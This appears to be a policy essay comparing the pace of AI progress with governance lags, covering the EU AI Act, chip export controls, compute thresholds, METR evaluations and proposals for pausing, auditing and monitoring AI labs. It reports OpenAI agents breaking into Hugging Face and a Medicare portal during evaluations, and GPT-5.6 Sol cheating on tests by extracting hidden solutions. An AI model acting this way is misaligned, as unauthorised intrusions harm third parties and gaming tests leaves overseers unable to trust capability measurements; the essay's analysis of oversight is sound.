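Negotiations took the first 40 of the 64 months, until the Act came into force in August 2024. The duties on general-purpose models began to apply a year later, but the Commission could not investigate developers, order changes or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers, in the first reported case of an AI agent carrying out a cyberattack that its developer had not intended.

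The 64-month figure overstates the delay for general-purpose models, because the 2021 proposal had no rules for them. Legislators wrote most of the rules for these models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the lag from that release was 44 months. The slow negotiation did let legislators respond to ChatGPT without starting a new law.

Other parts of the Act will apply even later. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to 2 December 2027. Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products now start on 2 August 2028. These dates are 80 and 88 months after the proposal, and 16 and 12 months after the original dates of August 2026 and August 2027, respectively.

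Enforcement can be slow even after a regulator has the power to act. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff just before the new powers began. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. One set covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

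In late November, the Commission was still collecting information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself and eventually impose fines or remove the model from the market. All of this would add to the 64 months.

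American states have been faster. New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act, which applies to developers of the most advanced models, in March 2025, and it takes effect 22 months later, in January 2027. But it covers much less than the EU's law, and its drafters could learn from a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Illinois's SB 315 doesn't require audits until 2028, so in December 2026 the first required audit is at least 13 months away.

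### Export controls and redesigned chips

Companies can also adapt to a rule, sometimes faster than officials can revise it. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of AI chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed of links to other chips. About a month later, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with slower links and the same computing performance. It later made a similar version of the H100.

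The US Commerce Department dropped the link-speed test in October 2023, 12 months after its first rules on chip exports to China. Nvidia then designed the H20, which stayed under the new performance limits but could read its memory faster than an H100, so it suited running trained models. In April 2025, 18 months later, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The government reversed this decision in July, and in December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200. The reversals had more to do with politics than with the speed of chip progress.

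Nvidia responded so quickly to the first rules because it only had to change an existing chip. Design is also the stage that AI seems most likely to speed up, while officials would still need time to notice a workaround, agree on a response and draft it. Faster design could therefore make export rules easier to evade even if chip doubling times stayed at two years.

However, a fixed limit on chip performance gets stricter as the best chips improve. The main performance limit in the 2023 rules was about 30% of an H100's peak performance, but only about 13% of a Blackwell chip's. Unless officials raise the limit, buyers bound by it fall further behind, though they can partly make up for this by buying more of the weaker chips.

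### Eighty-three days to report a breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the breach to 18 June and OpenAI's report to the government to 10 September, 84 days later. The breach happened early on 19 June in Australian time, so the interval was actually 83 days.

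Emails tabled in Australia's parliament show the delays at each stage. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. The company then took at least 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. It emailed a public tip-off inbox, where the agency that runs Medicare found the message a day and a half later. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

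The government was therefore responsible for only nine of the 92 days between the breach and the news reaching the prime minister's office. If OpenAI had reported the breach as soon as it knew, the delay would have been about a month shorter. Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew what its agent had done. OpenAI found out after the attack on Hugging Face, when it reviewed billions of past training and evaluation runs.

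Australia's own systems had not detected the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Without OpenAI's review, the lag might have been much longer. Measured reporting delays cover only the incidents that somebody found, so their average will be too short. OpenAI is now checking its agents' tests back to November 2025, and The Straits Times reports that the company is looking for other breaches. If it finds one from November 2025, the delay will already be more than a year.

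Changing the law will take longer than reporting the breach did. Information Age expects the government to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027, at least six months after the breach.

### Tests that ran out of tasks

Governments also rely on outside researchers to tell them how capable AI has become. One of the best-known measures is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The time horizon of the best models has been doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

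In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced an expanded set of tasks and used it to re-estimate the time horizons of 14 models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new set as "nearly saturated". The best models could do so many of the tasks that the rest no longer showed the limits of their abilities. Only five of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more (The Decoder, *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*).

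Time-horizon estimates became very imprecise. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The top of that range is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, or 15 months of progress at the usual pace. GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to measure because it cheated on so many tasks, for example by extracting hidden solutions. The Decoder reports estimates from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. That range covers about 18 months of progress, and METR considered none of the figures reliable.

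On 20 November, METR published results from longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), about nine months after it reported that the old task set was nearly saturated. If time horizons doubled every four months, they would have grown almost fivefold in that time.

AI has not yet taken over designing such tests. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. If AI becomes good at research before it becomes good at designing these tests, the people who write them will fall further behind.

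### Quick tests and slow audits

Testing a model before release is much quicker but covers less. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days and used five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR signed off on the final text.

Checking a company's own account of its risks can take months. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report included a section on how much its models could speed up AI research. A review by METR (2026), published on 8 May, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. By then, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview.

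Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August it said its models had not reached this point, and it gave METR 11 weeks for a more thorough audit that included internal data and staff interviews. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast by October as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to Anthropic's use of its own AI. In a comment quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra said she thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

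The test scores suggest that the pace changed around October 2025, about 13 months before the public learned of it. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because a single strong model could be a fluke and analysts need several more to identify a new trend. But some of the most informative scores came from three internal models that nobody outside the company could test.

This is stronger evidence that AI speeds up AI research than the staff surveys Cunningham and colleagues used in September. It is still hard to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%, and it covers only tasks that are easy to measure. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI is far less capable at real research work than on such tests. Between June and October, the length of the tasks OpenAI's systems could reliably complete inside the company grew much more slowly than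 METR's trend predicted. Naam's data come mainly from OpenAI and Google, so they don't contradict the finding about Anthropic, but they suggest that progress on tests can overstate how much has changed in practice.

### Doublings in each governance cycle

The table converts these lags into doublings at four constant rates.

| Case | Months | 24-month doubling | 12-month | 6-month | 3-month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
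| EU AI Act, from proposal to rules for high-risk AI in products | 88 | 3.7 | 7.3 | 14.7 | 29.3 |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to other high-risk rules | 80 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement for general-purpose models | 64 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 21.3 |
| The same enforcement, counted from ChatGPT's release | 44 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 7.3 | 14.7 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from bill to effect | 22 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
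| Second revision of US chip controls | 18 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Illinois audits, wait from December 2026 | at least 13 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup | 13 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| First revision of US chip controls | 12 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| METR's longer tasks | 9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Medicare breach, from breach to notice | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

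At the two-year pace, chips become about six times as good in the 64 months between the EU's proposal and enforcement. At the three-month pace, the same period holds 21 doublings, a factor of more than two million. Forethought thinks the current kind of chip technology has only six or seven doublings left, and at that pace they would run out in about 20 months, before the EU was halfway through negotiating the law. The largest numbers in the table therefore show how soon a constant doubling time would have to change, and can't be read as forecasts for chips.

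Doubling times would also shorten while legislators worked. Suppose chip doublings took 24 months, then 18, 14, 10 and so on, as they would with r at 5 and λ at 0.5. Nearly four doublings would occur during a 64-month legislative process that began at the start of the 24-month doubling, only about one more than at a steady two-year pace. If the process began two years later, almost seven would occur, and chips would probably reach their limits before it finished. So if legislators began early, far fewer doublings would pass before they finished than the last column suggests.

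For effective compute, however, something close to the last column has already happened, without an intelligence explosion. At about one doubling every three months, effective compute doubled about 20 times while the EU prepared and phased in its law. That pace relies on an estimate of algorithmic progress from data that end in 2023, so the true number of doublings could be quite different.

### Why compute thresholds lose their meaning

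Some laws decide which developers they cover by how much computation went into a model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, about half of what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Computation is easier to measure than danger, but it is only sometimes a proxy for risk, according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024).

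Two kinds of progress weaken a fixed threshold. Let p be the yearly growth factor of price-performance and a that of algorithmic efficiency. After t years,

cost of reaching the threshold = original cost / pᵗ

computation needed for the same capability = original computation / aᵗ

With p at 1.49 and a at 2.8, the two rates have very different effects.

| Improvement | Time to change tenfold | Effect on a fixed threshold |
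|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | 5.8 years | Training a model at the threshold costs a tenth as much, so more developers can afford it |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.2 years | A model trained with a tenth of the threshold can do what once required all of it |
| Both together | 1.6 years | The capability that once marked the threshold costs a tenth as much |

Better algorithms erode the threshold about two and a half times as fast as cheaper chips do. They also cause a worse kind of error, because they let capable models stay below the threshold, where the law doesn't apply. Cheaper chips instead bring more developers above it, so the law may burden companies it was never meant for.

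EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, 32 months before enforcement began. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every eight months, it fell 16-fold in that time. A developer could then have matched a 10²⁵-operation model from 2023 with about 6 × 10²³ operations. Ho and colleagues estimated halving times of 5 to 14 months, which would give a reduction of between fivefold and more than 80-fold. At the eight-month rate, the tenfold difference between the EU's threshold and California's amounts to only 2.2 years of algorithmic progress.

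The reduction could be smaller for developers who use little computation, because some improvements, including the transformer, help more in large training runs. These developers may also not know the leading companies' latest methods. But Bengio and colleagues report that gains in capability increasingly come after initial training, partly from letting a model use more computation to work out an answer. When users pay for that extra computation, it doesn't count towards a threshold on training.

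If chip price-performance started doubling every three months while algorithms kept their present pace, chips would improve faster than algorithms. Price-performance would grow 16-fold a year, and the cost of a training run at the threshold would fall tenfold in ten months. But new chips take time to make and install, so a speedup in software would probably affect thresholds first. In Chan and colleagues' central calculation, software becomes about 500 times as efficient in 17 months. If training became more efficient by the same factor, a capability that needed 10²⁶ operations at the start would need about 2 × 10²³ by the end, well below both thresholds.

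Adjusting the number regularly would not be simple, because whether it should rise or fall depends on which models legislators want to cover. A threshold has to rise about fivefold a year, along with the computation used for frontier training, if it is to cover only the largest models, but fall by a factor of 2.8 a year if it is to cover every model above a certain capability. After two years, two thresholds that started equal would differ by a factor of almost 200. The EU lets the Commission change its number without a new law and designate models below it, while California's legislature would have to amend SB 53.

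A threshold also works only if regulators know how much computation a developer used. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several organisations and researchers urge the EU to build the capacity to check the figures developers report. Scher and Thiergart say that most methods of checking an agreement between countries would need years of research and development first. Inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately if governments let them in. But if an agreement had to wait two years for better methods, improved algorithms would by then let developers get eight times as much out of the computation it allowed.

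### Months lost and progress missed

A governance lag can grow because an institution takes longer to act or because the technology changes faster. The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules is an example of the first, adding 16 months, or two-thirds of a doubling at the two-year pace. If the EU had kept its original 64-month schedule but chip doubling times had fallen to one year, there would have been 2.7 more doublings in that period than at the two-year pace, four times as many as the postponement added.

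The second kind of delay is easy to overlook because the institution still meets its usual deadlines. To keep the number of doublings it misses from rising, it would have to speed up as much as the technology does. If doubling times fell from two years to three months, the EU would have to go from proposal to enforcement in eight months, and OpenAI would have to find and report a breach like Medicare's in ten days. OpenAI could conceivably do that with better monitoring. The EU's eight months for the whole law would be shorter than the gap it now allows between the date a duty on general-purpose models applies and the date it can enforce that duty.

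Measuring AI can suffer from both problems at once, because longer tasks take longer to turn into tests. When METR times a person on a 16-hour task, each attempt takes two working days. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow from 16 hours to a working month in about 14 months, and each human attempt will then take a month. Estimating a task's length without having anyone do it avoids the wait but makes the result less certain.

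When many doublings pass before institutions act, the rules most at risk are those tied to a particular level of technology, such as compute thresholds, limits on chip exports and tests of what AI can do. Other rules would make as much sense after 20 doublings as after two, such as a duty to report breaches or the EU requirement, in force since August 2026, that chatbots identify themselves as AI.

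Faster progress also worsens Collingridge's dilemma about when to regulate. Legislators could act sooner, before they have much evidence, but Bengio and colleagues warn that this can entrench measures that don't work. If they wait, evidence about one generation of AI can be out of date before officials have finished collecting it.

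## What could close the gap between development and oversight

Fewer doublings would occur during a governance lag if development slowed or institutions acted faster. Legislators could also agree on rules before they need them, so that most of the lag has passed when an acceleration begins. Or they could accept the lag and make society better able to withstand what happens during it. Each approach has supporters but also a serious weakness.

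### Slowing development

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. As thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories wanted the means to slow down later and did not call for a slowdown now.

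Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He did not propose that they stop training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

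Suppose models would reach those levels in two years at the present pace. To delay that by a year, companies would have to cut the growth rate of effective compute by a third, so that it doubled every four and a half months instead of every three. A two-year delay would require a six-month doubling time. Either pace would still be much faster than the two-year doubling of chips.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same ongoing access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the plan and promised to admit evaluators too.

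The main objection is that companies are racing each other. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but none can risk doing so alone. A company that slowed down alone would lose customers to its rivals, which would keep developing more advanced AI. Amodei's plan puts the evaluators first because companies are more likely to keep an agreement if they can check that the others are keeping it.

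Even willing companies face legal problems, because competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support. He also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and wants tighter limits on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. That makes his third step harder, because he would be asking China to cooperate while trying to hold back its AI industry.

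According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese government said the proposal came from a "Cold War playbook".

Some critics doubt that Anthropic is in a position to lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei set out principles for legislation and described what Anthropic had already done voluntarily. He also defended Anthropic's "race to the top" strategy of competing at the frontier and pushing rivals to copy its safety practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that this strategy also encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence, and that a company could set the same example from second place.

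Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown but expected research to continue at the same speed. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he suggested companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead. That could reduce misuse, but it would do little to slow the feedback from AI to AI research, because companies use their newest models internally before releasing them.

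Companies have paused some work voluntarily. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training after the attack on Hugging Face. If effective compute doubles every three months, two weeks is about 15% of the doubling time. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI paused other work with its most capable models after another incident, and said it would resume training once it had better safeguards. By November, it was publishing results from GPT-6.2 Astra, so newer models seem to have followed soon after. These pauses show that a company can stop without waiting for its rivals, at least for a few weeks after an embarrassing failure, but they are weak evidence that it would accept a year's delay.

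### What governments have agreed to

American officials have already restricted access to some models. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, because officials judged it to be about as capable as Anthropic's models. The government could act this quickly because it already had the legal powers. But these restrictions applied to finished models and did not directly limit research inside the companies.

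On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. It could help outsiders learn what companies are doing, but a company could follow all of these measures without slowing its AI development.

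Four days earlier, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the next exchange was due by November. An incident channel could shorten delays like the 83 days before Australia heard about the Medicare breach, but only if the company had already found the problem. Slowing development would take a separate agreement and a way for each country to check on the other.

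### Deciding in advance

Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments should prepare their response in advance and activate it when evidence of one appears. They suggest requiring companies to report standard indicators of how far AI has taken over research. Companies might also have to meet conditions before continuing, such as reliably monitoring their automated research or limiting how much capabilities rise in a given period. Governments and data-centre operators could plan ahead for how to pause particular AI research workloads.

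Rules triggered when an indicator crosses a threshold would already have been through the slow work of drafting and negotiation. If regulators could act a month after the crossing, chips would advance by only a third of a doubling in that time, even with a doubling time of three months.

The difficulty is choosing the indicator and the threshold. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, including AI's performance on research tasks, how human researchers spend their time, the share of research spending that goes to computing power, and the number of times AI systems have tried to subvert research. Some track what the paper calls the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets.

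Chan, Padarath and colleagues say that no single metric is enough. An increase in AI's role in important decisions, for example, would be more worrying if defects in its work were also rising. This is sensible advice for an analyst, but relying on several metrics makes a legal trigger harder to write, because a company needs to know exactly when a duty applies.

Timing a threshold is also difficult. Anthropic reports that the share of its AI research that Claude completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If the rise was exponential, the share went from 10% to 25% in about six weeks. Legislators could spend months debating which of those two figures to use as a threshold, but the choice would change when it was reached by only about six weeks. How often companies had to report would matter more, because a company reporting twice a year could pass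 both thresholds between reports.

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) raise the more basic objection that nobody knows what values of these metrics would mean the risk is too high. They cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Some doubted that red lines would work, and one said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger of an intelligence explosion. Anthropic and Ajeya Cotra of METR have already disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold.

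Bodkin and colleagues propose a different trigger, based on whether people still understand the work. An independent auditor would pick an important piece of research, such as a change to the training method, and ask the people responsible to explain, without help from AI, its design, its behaviour and how they produced it. No single person would have to understand everything, as long as someone on the team understood each key part. If the team failed, it would have to stop developing that work, and any release that depended on it, until it had fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose permission to release anything.

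There are signs that developers' understanding of their code is declining. Bodkin and colleagues found that the code in leading open-source AI projects was growing while human review comments per line were falling. They also quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

Unlike a review of every change, these audits need not grow with the amount of AI work. If nobody understands 10% of a company's contributions, the chance that 20 randomly chosen audits include at least one of them is

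1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

and this is nearly the same whether the company produces a thousand contributions or a hundred thousand. The audits would be much worse at finding a single dangerous change. Twenty audits have a 2% chance of including one particular contribution among a thousand, and a 0.02% chance among a hundred thousand.

Passing an audit would not prove that the work was safe. The proposal doesn't require researchers to explain why a model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can do that reliably. The audits would also slow research to the speed at which people can understand it, so they would meet the same resistance from competing companies.

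A trigger gives power to whoever decides whether a company has met it. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow every company except its favourite.

### Speeding up oversight

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree. One response is to put overseers inside AI companies, so they don't have to wait for published reports. Chan and colleagues cite the resident government inspectors at American nuclear power stations as a model.

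Amodei's evaluators would examine training as it happened, report incidents and check whether the company followed its stated practices. They might have revealed Anthropic's speedup sooner, but they would have helped less with the Medicare breach, which OpenAI itself discovered only later.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose matching the timing of each check to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine what changes slowly, such as a company's management and safety culture, once or twice a year. A new training run, release or serious incident would prompt a separate review. Software would continuously monitor whatever can change within days, such as a model's settings and behaviour. Each conclusion would list the conditions it depends on and would lapse automatically if any of them stopped being true.

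With an automatic expiry, readers of METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report would have known when it came out that the findings no longer covered the company's best model, but someone would still have had to assess the new one. Auditors also haven't agreed on how much a model can change before they have to certify it again.

Thorough audits may be too slow to keep up with development. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The first is the best current practice. The second requires much deeper access, and Bodkin and colleagues estimate that an audit at this level would take months or longer. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

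Auditors may also lack independence, because the companies they audit usually choose and pay them, and they may fear losing future work if they are too critical. In other industries, a common warning sign is a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor that earned all its income in equal shares from six frontier AI companies would get almost 17% from each. Brundage and colleagues want the industry to develop other ways of paying auditors. They also want a body that audits the auditors, like the one the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. Many people who know enough to do the work also own shares in AI companies, and excluding them all could leave too few auditors.

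Governments could also use AI to speed up their own work. Chan and colleagues recommend finding safe ways to do so and preparing emergency plans for extreme AI progress. AI could read company reports, look for patterns in incidents and draft rules. But faster drafting would not have shortened the two years that legislators gave companies and regulators to prepare after the EU's AI Act came into force.

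A regulator would also have to trust the AI. The regulator would probably buy the system from a company it regulated, and the system might overlook the same faults as the models it was checking. Chan and colleagues say that the problem of using AI reliably to oversee other AI is still unsolved. They also want safeguards against governments misusing AI, such as publishing the instructions that official systems follow and giving citizens access to AI that can help them challenge unlawful decisions.

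### Resilience and evidence of harm

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They prefer to make society more resilient by strengthening defences against many kinds of attack or accident, collecting better evidence about harm and keeping the ability to respond to surprises. They are sceptical of drastic measures based on speculative risks. Concentrating AI in a few tightly controlled companies, for example, could create single points of failure and make society more fragile.

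Much of this is useful whether chips double in two years or three months. An email filter that stops fraudulent messages works against human criminals as well as AI systems, and a hospital with good backups can recover from either kind of attack. Resilience also doesn't require predicting when an acceleration will start. Rules based on real incidents are less likely to target the wrong problem. The early royal commission on motor cars made that mistake when it targeted dust.

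The argument for waiting is strongest if harm comes mostly from the use of AI across the economy, because slow adoption would then give regulators time to learn. Slow adoption gives less protection against AI systems that act outside their instructions during development. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were taking part in an internal evaluation and caused harm without any customer having to adopt them.

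The main objection is that some harms can't be undone. A society can't learn from a disaster it doesn't survive, and it may struggle to take back power from a small group that used AI to seize it. Chan and colleagues also point out that defence doesn't always speed up with attack. In cybersecurity, both sides can use AI and may keep pace with each other. In biology, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine.

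Resilience also takes time, because legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to build. If governments waited for clear evidence of harm before starting, the safeguards would come too late, just as a law would if a legislature waited to write it. Resilience complements the other approaches well, but it can replace them only if the worst harms are limited or arrive slowly.

### Why the route of acceleration matters

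The time available for any of these measures would depend on whether software or hardware drives the acceleration. Forethought expects that which one it is will also affect who controls AI.

| | Software | Chip technology | Chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it happens | Inside an AI company | Chip designers, chipmakers and their suppliers | Factories, mines and power plants |
| Earliest sign visible from outside | Perhaps none | Orders for masks, machines and wafers | New factories under construction |
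| Time before the improvement has much effect | Days to about three months | About 15 months after tape-out, for Nvidia's Rubin | Three to five years for a new fab |
| Countries most involved | United States | Also Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | Also China and the Gulf states |
| Concentration of power | Potentially very high | Lower | Lowest |

A software acceleration could give one company a large lead before its own government understood what was happening. Chan and colleagues say that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report. Visits by embedded evaluators and triggers that a company could set off before releasing a model would therefore matter most in this case.

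Even software research needs physical chips, which gives outsiders something to check. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* includes a metric for how a company divides its computing power between activities. As AI takes over research, a larger share should go to running AI researchers. OpenAI's share for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months, and monthly reports would reveal a change like that. But Brundage and colleagues consider it technically difficult to verify how a company has used its chips, and at lower levels of assurance auditors would have to rely on the company's own account.

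Producing better chips involves more companies, including TSMC, which makes most of the leading AI chips, and ASML, the only supplier of EUV machines. Officials could count chips as they leave a factory, record where they go and later inspect the data centres that received them. Several governments could delay an acceleration that relies on better chips, although each would lose business by doing so. This advantage for oversight is smaller if the acceleration also depends on building many more factories. Forethought expects that route to favour countries whose permissive regulations let them expand industry quickly, and those countries might be the least willing to admit inspectors.

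### Whether faster chips would defeat a cap

Faster chips would also make a limit on computing power harder to enforce. If an agreement limited how many chips a country could own, a three-month doubling time would let the country do 16 times as much computing with the same number of chips after a year. A limit on the operations in a training run would stay as strict, but a developer could hide a run more easily because it would need fewer chips.

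An H100 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed for 100 days does about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations, so a training run at California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations needs about 29,000 H100s. The table shows how many chips a developer would need to train an equally capable model after improvements in chips or software.

| Improvement | Chips needed | Time at the present pace | Time in an acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
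| None | 29,000 H100s | – | – |
| Chips 100 times as fast | 290 new chips | 13 years | 20 months |
| Software 500 times as efficient | 58 H100s | 6 years | 17 months |

The chip figures use two-year and three-month doubling times, and the hundredfold gain is Forethought's rough limit for current chip technology. The software figures use the present rate of algorithmic progress and Chan and colleagues' central calculation for an intelligence explosion.

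Inspectors would have little trouble finding a data centre with 29,000 chips, but 290 would fit in an ordinary-looking building. A register of chips would have to be extremely accurate, because if factories made three million of the new chips a year, losing track of one in ten thousand would be enough to conceal the run. So faster chips do weaken a cap, and could weaken it severely.

However, regulators would have some warning. If chips still took 15 months to get from tape-out to data centres, officials with access to chipmakers could measure a new design, tighten a limit on chip numbers and improve the register before many of the chips were running. Those months would help only if governments had already agreed who could change the limit.

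Software would give no comparable warning. A developer could use 58 H100s made years earlier, and the run would be far below a cap of 10²⁶ operations. Even a perfect register of chips would not help unless officials also lowered the cap, and a cap low enough to catch that run would cover much ordinary computing.
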